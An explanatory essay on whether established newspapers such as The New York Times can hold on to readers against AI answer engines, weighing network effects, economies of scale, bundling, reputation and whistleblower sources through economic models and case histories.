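# Network effects and reputation as advantages of established newspapers against AI answer engines

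## What do newspapers sell, and what do AI answer engines do with it?

A newspaper finds out what has happened, publishes an account of it, and earns money from readers and advertisers. An AI answer engine replies to questions in its own words, drawing on web pages that it may or may not link to. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Another is Google's AI Overview, an AI-written summary that appears above its search results. These services draw on news stories, among other pages, so someone who wants to know why a bridge has closed can now learn what a newspaper found out without opening the newspaper.

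People in the news business disagree about how much harm this does, most sharply over established publishers, which have a long record, a large newsroom and a name that most people knew before answer engines appeared. The New York Times is the usual example. These publishers have many readers, who tend to believe what they print, and people who bring them stories. Some of their executives expect those advantages to last or even grow. Others in the industry doubt that the advantages can survive when answer engines come between newspapers and their readers.

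### The work and the money

A newspaper's work can be divided into five stages. First, reporters find facts by reading court files, going to the scene, or taking a call from someone they know. This is original reporting, which adds facts to the public record rather than rewriting what others have published. A newsroom's source network consists of the people and institutions who regularly give it information, together with the reporters who know them. Second, reporters and editors check the story by looking for a document or a second witness, and ask anyone it accuses for a reply. Third, they present the story with a headline, pictures and perhaps a video. Fourth, the publisher has to reach readers, either through direct traffic (visits by people who go to its site or app themselves) or through referral traffic (visits through a link on another service, such as a search engine). Fifth, it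 has to earn money from subscriptions, advertising and licences (fees that other companies pay to use its work).

Finding and checking information is the expensive part of original reporting, but apart from licence fees, a newspaper earns money from that work only when it attracts readers. An answer engine leaves that work to the newspaper and takes over presenting the news and reaching readers, so publishers worry about it more than they would about an ordinary rival with its own reporters.

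The New York Times now gets most of its revenue from readers. *The New York Times Co. Q3 Profit Rises On Revenue Growth* (RTTNews) reports that in the third quarter of 2025 the company took in $494.6 million from subscriptions, about 71% of its revenue, along with $132.3 million from advertising and $73.9 million from licensing, affiliate fees (commissions on products that its reviewers recommend) and other business. A year later, digital-only subscriptions brought in $421.3 million of a total of $768.5 million, according to *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026). *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers* (Owen, 2026) reports 13.76 million subscribers, of whom 540,000 still took the printed paper. Some subscribers pay mainly for games or recipes, so these figures overstate what readers will pay for reporting alone.

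Newspapers used to depend much more on advertisers. *The Value of News* (Flew and Stepnik, 2024) describes the traditional arrangement as a two-sided market, in which the publisher sells news to its audience and sells the audience to advertisers. It quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who called news "a joint product with advertising" and warned that when the advertising goes, the news goes too. A publisher that relies on advertising loses a little money with each lost visit, while one that relies on subscriptions loses a chance to recruit a subscriber, which takes longer to show up in the accounts.

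### Why readers lean on a name

Flew and Stepnik classify news as both an experience good and a credence good. Economists use the first term for products whose quality buyers learn only by using them, such as a meal in an unfamiliar restaurant, and the second for products whose quality buyers may not know even afterwards. For example, a driver who pays a garage to replace a part deep in the engine usually can't tell whether the old part was worn out. Someone who reads that inspectors warned about a bridge two years before it closed can judge whether the story is clear and interesting, but she will probably never see the inspectors' file to check whether it is true.

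She can remember how the newspaper's earlier stories held up. Reputation here means how accurate readers expect an outlet to be, based on its past work, when they cannot check a story themselves. The driver does much the same when he goes back to the garage that has treated his neighbours honestly for twenty years. Reputation also gives publishers some reason to be accurate, since one with a valuable name stands to lose more from a false story than it could gain from one day's extra readers.

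A newspaper's reputation covers more than accuracy. Jaskold Gabszewicz and Resende (2012), in *Differentiated credence goods and price competition*, model two newspapers whose readers care about both political stance and the accuracy of the news. If readers do care about both, loyalty to a newspaper is only partial evidence that they think it accurate, since some may simply like its politics.

Readers rarely put a price on a single article. They buy a bundle, much of which they do not want, and Flew and Stepnik observe that a subscriber is as likely to be committing to a news "brand" as to any particular item. They count the *Financial Times* and *The New York Times* among the publishers that have used a strong name to sell subscriptions, but add that most publishers have not had that option.

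### Moats, network effects and economies of scale

Investors call an advantage a moat if rivals cannot easily copy it and it protects a firm's profits over time. The only petrol station on a small island has a moat if nobody can find a second plot to build on. Writers on the media use the word for several different things, which should be kept apart.

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user because more people use it. Each friend who joins a messaging app, for example, gives you one more person to write to. An indirect network effect works across two groups, each of which attracts more of the other. Shoppers bring stallholders to a street market, and the stallholders' goods bring more shoppers. For a newspaper, the two groups would be readers and either advertisers or sources. If readers attract advertisers but the advertisements attract no further readers,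 the newspaper has a good business but no indirect network effect.

Newspapers have very large economies of scale: the cost per reader falls as readership grows, because reporting a story costs the same however many people read it and each extra copy costs almost nothing. A $100,000 investigation costs $10 per reader for a paper with 10,000 readers and one cent per reader for a paper with ten million, so the larger paper can afford investigations that the smaller one cannot. But an additional reader does nothing directly for the other readers, who benefit only if the publisher spends the savings on more reporting or a lower price. The low cost of copying also helps anyone else who wants to pass the story on, including an answer engine.

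### How an answer engine uses a news story

The main services in late 2026 are Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode (a form of Google Search that answers like a chatbot), OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Perplexity, from a smaller company that set out to challenge Google. Yahoo joined them in January 2026 with Scout. Each handles a news story in roughly the same steps.

Suppose a national newspaper, the *Courier*, reports at seven in the morning that the Tessel Bridge has closed because inspectors found cracked cables, and that the same inspectors warned the roads agency two years ago. By nine, other sites have rewritten the story. At noon, a woman who does not subscribe to the *Courier* asks an answer engine why the bridge closed and whether anyone knew it was unsafe.

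Training happened months earlier. The AI company ran a very large body of text, including old journalism, through a model and adjusted it until it could predict well how a passage continues. In the process, the model picked up the patterns of the language and many facts. Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025), for which researchers at Columbia University interviewed 34 people in news and technology, reports that The New York Times found its own content made up 1.2 per cent of a recreated version of the dataset behind GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The *Courier* loses no readers at noon because of this step, since the training text stops before the bridge closed. It might lose someone who asked about a 2015 closure, because the model could answer from training alone, without fetching a page it could link to.

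A crawler is a program that copies web pages for a search index, model training or retrieval. The large AI companies run separate crawlers for separate purposes. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, sorts them as follows in its *Bot reference*.

| Company | Mainly for training | For a search index | Fetches a page on a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
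| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none in the list | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

The *Courier* can say in its robots.txt, a file that states which crawlers may copy a website, that it admits search crawlers and refuses training ones, but crawlers don't have to obey the file. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that OpenAI removed the wording that had put ChatGPT-User under robots.txt in December 2025. OpenAI's instructions on the file now cover only its search and training crawlers.

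Google is a harder case because its AI answers draw on the same index as its ordinary search results. Neil Vogel, the chief executive of the American magazine publisher People Inc., said in Axios' *AI is the biggest threat to media — and the biggest buyer* (2026) that "we can't actually block Google". Google has since tested a setting that, according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, lets a site keep its pages out of AI answers without lowering its rank in other results. A site that uses the setting gets no visits from those answers. Opting out also wouldn't keep the facts about the bridge from the woman at noon, because rewritten versions would still be available on other sites.

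Retrieval starts when she presses the key. The engine fetches current pages for the model to base its answer on, and it usually runs more searches than the one she typed. Google calls this "query fan-out". The model generates several related queries at once, in this case perhaps one on the cause of the closure and another on the bridge's inspection history. Google's ranking systems then pick pages from the index, where the *Courier*'s story competes with copies of it. Google advises website owners to publish first-hand material rather than summaries of what others have published. That ought to favour the *Courier*, but it doesn't guarantee the ranking in any particular search. If a rewrite ranks higher, the woman reads the *Courier*'s discovery under another publisher's name.

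The model then writes the answer from the pages it has received. The answer might be two sentences, reporting that inspectors found cracked cables and that the roads agency had been warned two years before. It keeps the findings but mostly leaves out the *Courier*'s headline, photographs and prose, and may leave out its name. If the two sentences satisfy her, she does not open the article, so the *Courier* cannot show her advertisements or offer her a subscription or a newsletter. Perplexity has advertised this as a convenience, telling users "There is no need to click on different links".

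Links give the publisher a chance to win the reader back. Google shows them in and around its answers, and Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, announced changes meant to help people find original content. Google has also extended its Preferred Sources feature to its AI answers, so a reader who has chosen the *Courier* as a favourite can easily spot its links there (Google, *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*). Readers who have never heard of the *Courier* may also click. Google has not yet established that more prominent links produce more visits.

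The *Courier* loses nothing when an answer engine tells a man about the bridge if he would never have read a newspaper story about it. A woman who read the story in the *Courier*'s app at breakfast has no need to ask an answer engine about it at noon. A publisher with many readers like her has much less to fear from answer engines than one whose readers mostly arrive from Google.

### Who keeps the reader?

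The hopeful argument for established publishers is that their reach, sources and reputation protect them, and that AI makes all three worth more. Software can now produce readable prose at almost no cost, so the prose itself is worth little, but the facts in it still have to come from reporters whom sources trust enough to call. On this view, a large readership pays for those reporters, and a familiar name helps people decide which account to believe.

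David Rubin, the chief brand and communications officer of The New York Times Company, believes that reputation, at least, is an advantage for established newspapers. He told Digiday's *Brand authority and trust are becoming publishers’ newest AI assets* that the media and marketing people he met at Cannes in 2026 agreed that "trust is likely to matter more than ever and be elusive and hard-won". Jon Roberts of People Inc. made a similar point in the article. Both men work for companies whose business depends on advertisers and readers believing this. Digiday judged the data on publishers' standing in AI answers to be "largely anecdotal".

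The opposing view is that readers form habits around the place where they get answers, and the newspaper becomes a supplier they hardly notice. Jim Lanzone, the chief executive of Yahoo, comes close to this view. *Yahoo CEO calls AI search an 'existential issue' for publishers* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports his remarks in New York in October 2026. He said that publishers and search engines had lived for 27 or 28 years under a "social contract" in which publishers let search engines copy their pages and search engines sent readers back. He argued that AI answers break this contract, and that "You can't run a business that way". He also said traffic had fallen by 60 to 70 per cent, but this is weak evidence because he didn't name the publishers or the period. Lanzone has a commercial interest in the argument, since Yahoo competes with Google and promotes its own product, Scout, on the strength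 of its links. But publishers without such a product share his worry. One news executive told the Tow Center that publishers had built audiences on other companies' platforms and in effect rented them, until "the landlord evicted us".

The two camps agree that AI services need publishers. Lanzone said in Search Engine Land's *Yahoo CEO* that these services will not have the material for great answers "if publishers aren't healthy", which is close to what the publishers say about their own value. The camps disagree about whether being needed brings a newspaper any readers or money. Sajeeda Merali, who heads the Professional Publishers Association in Britain, thinks the answer depends heavily on size. She told Digiday that her members have specialised knowledge, but that "scale largely dictates who gets invited to that deal room". If she is right, the advantages could be real for The New York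 Times but worth very little to most of the publishers who hope to share them.

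## Do newspapers have network effects?

Newspapers arguably once had an indirect network effect through their advertisements. A shop announcing a sale wants to reach as many people as it can, so it buys space in the paper with the most readers. Someone looking for a job or a used car wants to see as many offers as possible, so she buys the paper with the most advertisements. A paper that gets ahead with either group therefore tends to get ahead with both. The media scholar Lars Furhoff set out this argument, now known as the circulation spiral, in 1973. It implies that the smaller of two competing papers will eventually have to close.

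Gabszewicz, Garella and Sonnac (2006), in *Newspapers' market shares and the theory of the circulation spiral*, distinguish two versions of the circulation spiral. In the advertising-driven spiral, readers want the advertisements themselves. In the quality-driven spiral, the larger paper earns more from advertisers, spends the money on more reporters, better pictures or quicker delivery, and so attracts readers even if they don't care about advertisements. Furhoff thought that readers expect as much from a poor paper as from a rich one, so the richer paper sets a standard that the poorer one cannot afford. The quality-driven spiral works only if the owner puts the money back into the paper.

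### A model with two papers

How far the spiral goes depends on how loyal readers are. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers. Two papers serve one city. Readers are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 according to, for example, their politics, with Paper 1 at 0 and Paper 2 at 1. A reader at point x loses t × x in satisfaction by taking Paper 1 and t × (1 − x) by taking Paper 2, so t measures how strongly readers prefer the paper closer to them. Each reader also gains k times the share of the city that takes the same paper, because advertisers follow readers. The strength of this feedback, k, depends on how readily advertisers follow readers and how much readers value the advertisements, and it is zero if either of these is zero.

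The papers charge p1 and p2. Somewhere along the line is a reader who finds them equally good, which means that

k·x − t·x − p1 = k·(1 − x) − t·(1 − x) − p2

Everyone to her left takes Paper 1, so x is also Paper 1's share of readers. Solving for it gives

Paper 1's share = 1/2 + (p2 − p1) / (2(t − k))

Now let t be 1 and let Paper 1 be cheaper by 0.1.

| Strength of feedback (k) | Paper 1's share of readers |
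|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 100% |

The same small price cut gains Paper 1 five points of readership without feedback and 25 points when k is 0.8. The lower price first brings in five points. Advertisers then move towards Paper 1, which brings another four points, then 3.2, and so on, each gain 0.8 times the one before. If k is greater than t, each gain is larger than the last, and the process stops only when one paper has every reader. The formula no longer applies in that case, and even at equal prices, any accident that put one paper slightly ahead would lead to it taking every reader.

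In the model, a newspaper that holds 75 per cent of a city when k is 0.8 would hold about 56 per cent if k were 0.1, with the same prices and journalism.

*Concentration in the Press Industry and the Theory of the "Circulation Spiral"* (Gabszewicz, Laussel and Sonnac, 2002) presents an earlier model that is similar to this one, except that publishers choose their own prices and some readers dislike advertisements. If most readers like advertisements, one publisher can end up with both the readers and the advertisers. If most dislike them, the paper with more advertising has fewer readers at equal prices, and the spiral does not start.

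Even where readers like advertisements, the smaller paper can survive. In the 2006 model by Gabszewicz and colleagues, one paper starts with a larger natural following, and advertisers divide their budgets in proportion to readership. Each reader of the smaller paper weighs the advertisements she would gain by switching against how much she would mind the other paper's politics. Those who mind least leave first, advertisers move their spending in response, and a few more readers leave. For example, if 60 per cent of readers lean towards the larger paper, and half of the smaller paper's natural readers would switch if its rival carried every advertisement, the larger paper's share rises from 60 to 64 per cent, then to 65.6, and levels off at about 67. By then the smaller paper has lost a sixth of its natural readers.

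Their "survival condition" for the smaller paper is that 2 × s × A × m must be less than 1, where s is readers' taste for advertisements, A is the number of advertisers and m is the smaller paper's natural share of readers. This condition is slightly too weak. If m is 0.4 and s × A is 1.1, the product is 0.88, which meets the condition, yet their own equation takes the larger paper past 100 per cent of readers in the seventh round. Requiring s × A to be less than 1, which they mention as sufficient, is safer. It means the smaller paper survives if some of its readers would stay even when all the advertisements were in the larger one.

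*The media and advertising* (Anderson and Gabszewicz, 2005) adds the caveat that advertisers may buy space in several papers at once. Those who do have less reason to abandon the smaller ones.

### Do readers want the advertisements?

Advertisers want readers. In *The Differentiated Effect of Advertising on Readership*, Ivaldi and Muller-Vibes (2018) jointly estimated how readership affects advertising and how advertising affects readership, using 282 French newspapers and magazines from 2004 to 2006. At a given price for advertising space, a publication with 1 per cent more readers attracted about 1.5 per cent more advertising.

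The evidence is much weaker for the readers' half of the loop, in which more advertising attracts more readers. In the same data, 1 per cent more advertising raised the readership of entertainment magazines by an average of 1.47 per cent but lowered that of newspapers by 0.7 per cent, so k in the model was positive for magazines and negative for newspapers. Ivaldi and Muller-Vibes suggest that advertisements in specialist magazines cover the subject readers bought the magazine for, whereas newspaper readers want the news and find the advertisements in the way. However, the effect varied considerably between newspapers, and the data count pages of advertising without separating job listings from perfume advertisements.

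In *Newspapers and Magazines*, Chandra and Kaiser (2016) review the economic research on print and call the results very mixed. Older work on American and British newspapers and a later study of Dutch ones found that readers appreciated advertising, while studies of Belgian and American newspapers found readers indifferent to it. Research on German magazines found that advertisers value readers more than readers value advertisements, and that readers liked advertisements best where they were informative. It also found that publishers sold copies at around cost or below it and made their profits from advertisers.

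That last result may explain much of the disagreement. Readers look for a list of vacant flats, but usually not for a full-page picture of a watch. If this explanation is right, classified advertisements probably accounted for most of a newspaper's spiral, and a newspaper that lost them would lose most of its network effect even if it kept its other advertisers.

The spiral plausibly helped create one-newspaper cities, but Chandra and Kaiser knew of no empirical study of its effect on the number of papers. Economies of scale are the obvious rival explanation. In research Chandra and Kaiser cite, producing the first copy made up 40 to 50 per cent of a newspaper's total production costs, which favours whichever paper can divide that cost among more readers. But work by the economist J. N. Rosse found that these economies had stayed roughly constant since 1939 while competing newspapers kept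 disappearing, so they do not easily explain the timing. Television and the move to the suburbs also took readers from city papers.

### The one-paper city and its end

Among American cities with a daily newspaper, the share with more than one fell from 38.7 per cent in 1923 to 3.4 per cent in 1963, according to figures that Chandra and Kaiser quote from Rosse. The business was very profitable for the owners who remained.

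Warren Buffett, who owned the *Buffalo News* through Berkshire Hathaway, described the spiral between readers and advertisers in his 2006 letter to shareholders, quoted in *Warren Buffett's thoughts on the newspaper industry*. Most families, he wrote, felt they needed a daily paper, but few wanted to buy a second. Advertisers chose the paper that sold the most copies, and readers tended to prefer the one with the most advertisements and news. He called the result "Survival of the Fattest". Once the other papers had gone, the survivor could raise its prices for readers and advertisers nearly every year.

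Buffett added that no paper in a one-paper city could avoid large profits, "however bad the product or however inept the management". The quality-driven version of the spiral may describe how a paper won its city, but afterwards the owner could keep the money, and readers had nowhere else to go. The feedback between readers and advertisers protected him, as did the cost of starting a rival paper, and neither required good journalism.

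By 2006 Warren Buffett thought the newspaper business was in lasting decline. For most of the twentieth century a newspaper had been the easiest place to find a job or learn the price of groceries, but now it had free competitors that were "only a click away". He doubted that newspapers as people knew them would ever have existed if cable television and the internet had come first. He also warned prospective buyers that high fixed costs, which greatly help a growing paper, hurt a shrinking one. For example, if first-copy costs such as the newsroom make up 45 per cent of a paper's total and stay the same when it loses half its circulation, the cost per copy rises by 45 per cent, even if all other costs fall in line with circulation.

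The website Craigslist affected classified advertising roughly as one would expect from the model. Local newspapers had charged monopoly rates for listings, and Craigslist let people post most of them for free. Chandra and Kaiser report that a 2014 study by Kroft and Pope found that Craigslist's arrival directly reduced classified advertising in print newspapers. Another 2014 study, by Seamans and Zhu, found that the damage then spread to circulation and to display advertising, the larger advertisements that shops and brands buy. This second finding is the best evidence here that the sides of a newspaper's business supported each other, because a shock to one harmed the others.

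Search advertising weakened the other half of the loop. A plumber who pays to appear beside a search for plumbers reaches people who want one at that moment, so he doesn't need a newspaper to gather an audience. American newspapers' advertising revenue, adjusted for inflation, fell by almost 70 per cent between 2000 and the time Chandra and Kaiser were writing. They also blame falling circulation and the 2008 financial crisis, so the internet's share of the loss is uncertain.

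Newspapers had a network effect between buyers and sellers of things like used sofas, since each group went where it could find the other. This had little to do with news, and news was not enough to keep them once a website could bring them together more cheaply. The same network effect now benefits websites that employ no reporters.

### Berkshire comes back

Berkshire sold its dozens of newspapers in 2020. Funk recalls that Buffett concluded the industry was "toast", though he thought papers with a national brand, such as *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*, might still do well (*Warren Buffett's company takes a $350 million stake*, 2026). In the last three months of 2025, Berkshire bought about 5.07 million shares in The New York Times Company, worth $351.7 million at the end of the year (Stempel, *Berkshire Hathaway discloses investment in New York Times*, 2026).

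Bloomberg Law's *Berkshire Cuts Amazon Stake, Makes Bet on New York Times* (2026) calls the New York Times stake Buffett's last new bet as chief executive. Funk notes that one of Buffett's colleagues may have chosen it, since the filings do not show who at Berkshire made a purchase and Buffett generally handled investments of more than $1 billion himself.

Berkshire kept buying after Greg Abel became chief executive in January 2026. HoldingsIntel's *Position history for Berkshire Hathaway Inc's holdings in New York Times Co*, which draws on the company's regulatory filings, lists 15.1 million shares for the first quarter of 2026 and 15.7 million for the second, worth about $1.1 billion. The listed share price fell from about $83 to $69.51 between the two quarters, so the stake lost value even though Berkshire held more shares.

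Berkshire's purchase of New York Times shares deserves some weight because Berkshire had owned newspapers and given up on them. But the stake made up only 0.4 per cent of its reported share portfolio, and investors buy shares because they look cheap as well as because the business has a lasting advantage over competitors. The purchase is also weak evidence for the old spiral between readers and advertisers, because the Times is now a different kind of business. Sherwood News' *Berkshire Hathaway invests in The New York Times* (2026) describes it as a "games-cooking-news powerhouse". Most of its revenue comes from subscribers, so any advantage it gets from its size must come from something other than classified advertising.

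### Cost per subscriber

The most obvious advantage of size is that a newspaper can spread its costs over more subscribers. The New York Times Company says its costs are over $2 billion a year, and Owen counted 13.76 million subscribers to its products. The table shows what $2 billion comes to per subscriber at that number and at some smaller ones.

| Subscribers | Cost per subscriber, per year | Per month |
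|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $2,000 | $167 |
| 5 million | $400 | $33 |
| 10 million | $200 | $17 |
| 13.76 million | $145 | $12 |

A rival with one million subscribers would need $2,000 a year per subscriber to match the Times. If it could raise only the $145 per subscriber that the Times needs, it would have to either lose more than $1.8 billion a year or keep to a budget of $145 million and publish much less.

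These sums are rough. The $2 billion includes spending on printing, technology, marketing and games as well as reporters, and some of it rises with the number of subscribers, so the true gap is smaller than the one in the table. Advertising and licences also fund part of it. A rival would not need to match everything the Times does, since a paper that covers only finance or one city can be better on that subject for a fraction of the money.

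This is an economy of scale, but if the company spends the savings on its journalism, the result can look much like a network effect, with more readers paying for better reporting that attracts more readers. Gabszewicz and colleagues found that this quality-driven spiral follows the same equations as the advertising-driven one. There is some evidence that newspapers compete in this way. Berry and Waldfogel, whose research Chandra and Kaiser summarise, compared newspapers with restaurants in American cities of different sizes. Larger cities had a wider range of restaurants, but they had better newspapers rather than many more kinds of them. Even in very large cities, the leading paper kept at least 20 per cent of the market. Their explanation is that a newspaper improves by hiring reporters and editors, a cost that does not depend on the number of copies.

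A rival with enough money can overcome an economy of scale, but overcoming a network effect also requires persuading two groups of people to move at about the same time. A rich owner can hire 500 good reporters tomorrow, and their work will be as useful to his first thousand readers as to his first million, though he will lose money for years, perhaps for ever. A new classified site with no listings is useless to its first visitor, however much its owner has spent on it.

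The cost advantage also shrinks as rivals grow. A paper that goes from one million subscribers to two million saves $1,000 a year per subscriber, while the Times would save about $10 per subscriber by adding another million. A competitor with ten million subscribers would spend about $55 a year more on each than the Times does, or less than $5 a month. That might be tolerable for a paper that its readers liked better. Local papers with tens of thousands of subscribers have a severe cost disadvantage, which the internet has not reduced.

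In one respect, economies of scale are a more durable advantage than network effects. Users who leave a network make it worse for those who remain, which gives them a reason to leave too, but a newspaper that loses a tenth of its subscribers can publish an edition just as good the next day. The newspaper gets worse later if the publisher cuts the newsroom, and a publisher with savings can delay those cuts.

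### Reading what others read

A newspaper might have a direct network effect if people wanted to read it because others did, since each additional reader would make it a little more useful to the rest. For example, someone who works in a ministry may read a particular paper because the minister reads it, and a bond trader needs to know what other traders read that morning. Anderson and Gabszewicz describe something similar for television, where adults retell jokes from last night's programmes and children copy the heroes.

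None of the studies above measures the effect for newspapers, and there are reasons to think it is small for most of them. A person can join a conversation about the Tessel Bridge after reading any account of it, including a rival's rewrite or two sentences from an answer engine. The social value therefore comes mainly from the story, and the newspaper adds to it only where people care that others saw its particular version, as they may with an editorial, a columnist or a front page that people talk about. This is true of a few national and financial papers, and perhaps of a local paper in a town where everybody still reads it.

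Some apparent network effects among readers come from newspapers' choice of content. Chandra and Kaiser describe a study by George and Waldfogel, who used newspaper sales by postal district in the United States. Black Americans were more likely to buy a daily paper in places with more black residents, and white Americans in places with more white residents. George and Waldfogel traced this pattern to newspapers covering what their larger groups of readers wanted. Readers gained from having many similar people nearby because publishers could spread the fixed costs of serving them over more sales. A new paper could win those readers by covering their concerns better.

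The Times may have a clearer network effect in its games. Wordle is more fun if your sister has done the same puzzle and you can compare scores, so a better puzzle that she doesn't play is a poor substitute. This protects Wordle against other word games, but it does not make the paper's reporting more valuable.

### News, recipes and crosswords

Bundling is selling several products for one price. The Times sells news together with games, recipes and *The Athletic*, a sports publication. Suppose Ann would pay $8 a month for news and $2 for games, while Ben would pay $2 for news and $8 for games. If the publisher sells the two separately, the best it can do is charge $8 for each and earn $16. If it sells them together for $10, Ann and Ben both subscribe and it earns $20. This works because giving Ann access to games she hardly plays costs the publisher almost nothing. It would not work with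 products that are expensive to make for each customer, such as shoes and bread.

The numbers are invented, but they show how a bundle can bring in more money without a network effect. Ben's use of the crossword does not make the news more valuable to Ann. Bundling is an economy of scale, because the publisher pays once for each product and the cost per subscriber falls as more people subscribe. A games department that cost $5 million a year would come to 36 cents per subscriber at the Times and $100 per subscriber at a city paper with 50,000 subscribers.

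Tim Franklin, a professor at Northwestern University's journalism school, told Funk that struggling local newspapers might learn from the Times by offering online games and local sports coverage that readers can't get elsewhere. Sports coverage is the stronger suggestion. A local paper can buy puzzles cheaply from an outside supplier, but so can every other paper, so puzzles give readers no reason to choose one over another. Reports on the town's football team have a small audience, but there may be no other source for them.

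The print newspaper was also a bundle. Buffett mentions sport, finance, politics, job advertisements and grocery prices, all of which the internet offered separately, often free. The new bundle could come undone in the same way, because a bundle lasts only as long as its parts are hard to replace. Recipes are among the easiest newspaper products for an answer engine to supply. Games are safer, since people who enjoy solving crosswords don't want to be told the answers.

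The Times's advantages of size are therefore mostly economies of scale, with a small network effect in the games and possibly another among readers who need to know what their colleagues have read. If its journalism still has a strong indirect network effect, that effect is unlikely to depend on advertisers. It more plausibly links readers with sources, since people who want the public to know something have a reason to take it to a widely read paper.

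## Does a large readership bring a newspaper stories that others cannot get?

Suppose an inspector of the Tessel Bridge kept a copy of the warning she sent to the roads agency. She wants the public to know about it without losing her job. She could give the copy to the *Courier*, give it to the town's weekly paper, or post it online herself. If she picks the *Courier* because so many people read it, its large readership has brought it a story. The story may attract more readers, which would give the next person with a document to leak a stronger reason to choose the *Courier*.

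A large readership could create an indirect network effect by attracting sources whose stories bring in more readers. For that to happen, sources have to care about an outlet's size or about things that tend to come with it: influence over people who can act, protection from employers and prosecutors, and a reputation that makes the public believe the documents they provide. Editors have to see that a document matters and be willing to publish it. The story then has to bring in readers who stay, even though rivals may copy it within minutes.

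Two numbers determine how much the loop adds. Let a be the percentage rise in exclusive stories when readership rises by 1 per cent, and b the percentage rise in readership when exclusive stories rise by 1 per cent. If a rival closes and the *Courier* picks up 10 per cent more readers, the loop turns that gain into roughly

10 / (1 − a × b) per cent

With a at 0.5 and b at 0.1, the gain becomes 10.5 per cent, so the loop hardly matters. With a at 0.9 and b at 0.8, it becomes about 36 per cent. Because a and b are multiplied together, the loop stays weak if exclusives don't bring in readers, even when sources strongly prefer big papers.

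None of the studies below estimates either number. An estimate would require newsrooms' own records of tips, including the ones they turned down, from years when readership rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the news. Such records may never become public, because they could identify sources whose employers might fire them.

### What sources look for

The available research consists mostly of interviews. For *Human Sources* (2013), Dreyfus, Lederman and colleagues interviewed five whistleblowers and 19 journalists from news organisations covering 11 countries. Both groups gave most weight to whether exposure in an outlet was likely to stop the wrongdoing and whether the outlet could keep the source's identity secret. Several whistleblowers ranked change above anonymity. Whistleblowers also cared about the reputation of the journalist and the publication, how the story would be treated,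 and the audience, though a small readership of politicians could suit them as well as a large readership. Some gave a reporter a small piece of information first to see how he handled it.

One journalist in the study, who managed an outlet's anonymous submission box, noticed that a story on a topic often brought in a stream of related material. This is the nearest the research comes to observing the loop directly. But the material came in because the outlet had covered the topic, which a specialist newsletter can also do, and the people who seemed closest to the events were the least likely to send original documents.

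*Whistleblowers losing faith in media impact* (Techo, 2023) describes interviews by Karin Assmann of the University of Georgia with 16 whistleblowers who had gone to journalists between the 1970s and the 2010s. Audience size mattered to Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive, who checked the ratings of the American television programme *60 Minutes* and knew it would reach millions. Tom Drake, who exposed excessive spending at the National Security Agency (NSA), instead needed a reporter who understood encryption and looked for one.

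Dreyfus and colleagues picked whistleblowers whose stories major outlets had covered, which probably makes major outlets look more attractive than they are. Somebody who took a file to a small paper and never heard back would not be in the sample.

The Government Accountability Project's *Working with Whistleblowers* (2017), a guide for journalists, warns that word spreads quickly about an outlet that uses sources and abandons them, and that information then stops coming. The Tech Worker Handbook, which advises employees of technology companies, points out that people who publish their own stories lose the checking and corroboration that an established outlet provides. They would have to convince strangers by themselves that their warnings were genuine.

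### Two leaks that passed the Times by

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents revealing the scale of the agency's surveillance to the film-maker Laura Poitras and to Glenn Greenwald, who wrote for *The Guardian*. The journalist Peter Maass later asked him why he hadn't gone to the major American outlets. In a reply quoted by Poynter, Snowden said that many of them had stopped acting as a check on power after the 11 September 2001 attacks, for fear of seeming unpatriotic. Maass told WNYC Studios that Snowden also believed Poitras and Greenwald would not hold back the story. *The New York Times* had held back its own story on warrantless wiretapping for a year.

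Beaujon (2014) reports that the Times's editors stopped the wiretapping story in autumn 2004, over the objections of its two reporters, after White House officials warned that publishing it could be catastrophic. Dean Baquet, who was running the paper by 2014, said it was "really painful" to lose the Snowden stories, and that he had become far more sceptical of government requests not to publish.

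The Times had plenty of readers, but Snowden doubted its courage to publish, not its accuracy. A newspaper therefore needs a reputation among sources for publishing their stories and protecting them, as well as a reputation among readers for accuracy, and it can lose one while keeping the other. The stories still went to established publishers, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*, so the industry did not lose them.

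An anonymous source, "John Doe", offered the Panama Papers to the German daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung* through an encrypted channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panama Papers source reveals reasons behind leaking explosive documents* (2016). The papers were internal files of Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The newspaper shared the files with other outlets, and they began publishing together in April 2016, more than a year after the offer.

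In *Panama Papers Source Offers Documents To Governments, Hints At More To Come* (2016), a statement that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published, John Doe wrote that editors at several major outlets had reviewed documents from the leak and chosen not to cover them. He also wrote that WikiLeaks had repeatedly failed to answer its tip line. He did not name the outlets, so outsiders cannot check his claim about them. If he was right, the outlets' standing brought them the files, but their editors wasted that advantage by not covering them.

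The Times was not among the Panama Papers partners. Fortune's *Behind the Panama Papers* (2016) reported that, according to unnamed insiders, ICIJ avoided certain large American companies because they cooperate badly on big stories. ICIJ had not commented on its choice. The project reached a worldwide audience by combining many outlets' readers, which is one way a source can reach many people without going to the largest paper.

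### A weekly paper and a kitchen table

In September 2022 the *North Shore Leader*, a Long Island weekly with a mostly part-time staff, questioned how the reported wealth of a local candidate for Congress, George Santos, had gone from essentially nothing to as much as $11 million in two years. The Anchorage Daily News' *A tiny paper in Long Island broke the George Santos scandal* (2022) traces the story to people the publisher, Grant Lally, already knew. A builder had driven Santos to see mansions Santos claimed to own, but Santos wouldn't let him inside. A state senator called to say that a house Santos claimed in the Hamptons belonged to somebody else. Lally had run for the same seat three times and stayed in touch with his old campaign staff, and reporters in Manhattan would find it hard to build that kind of source network.

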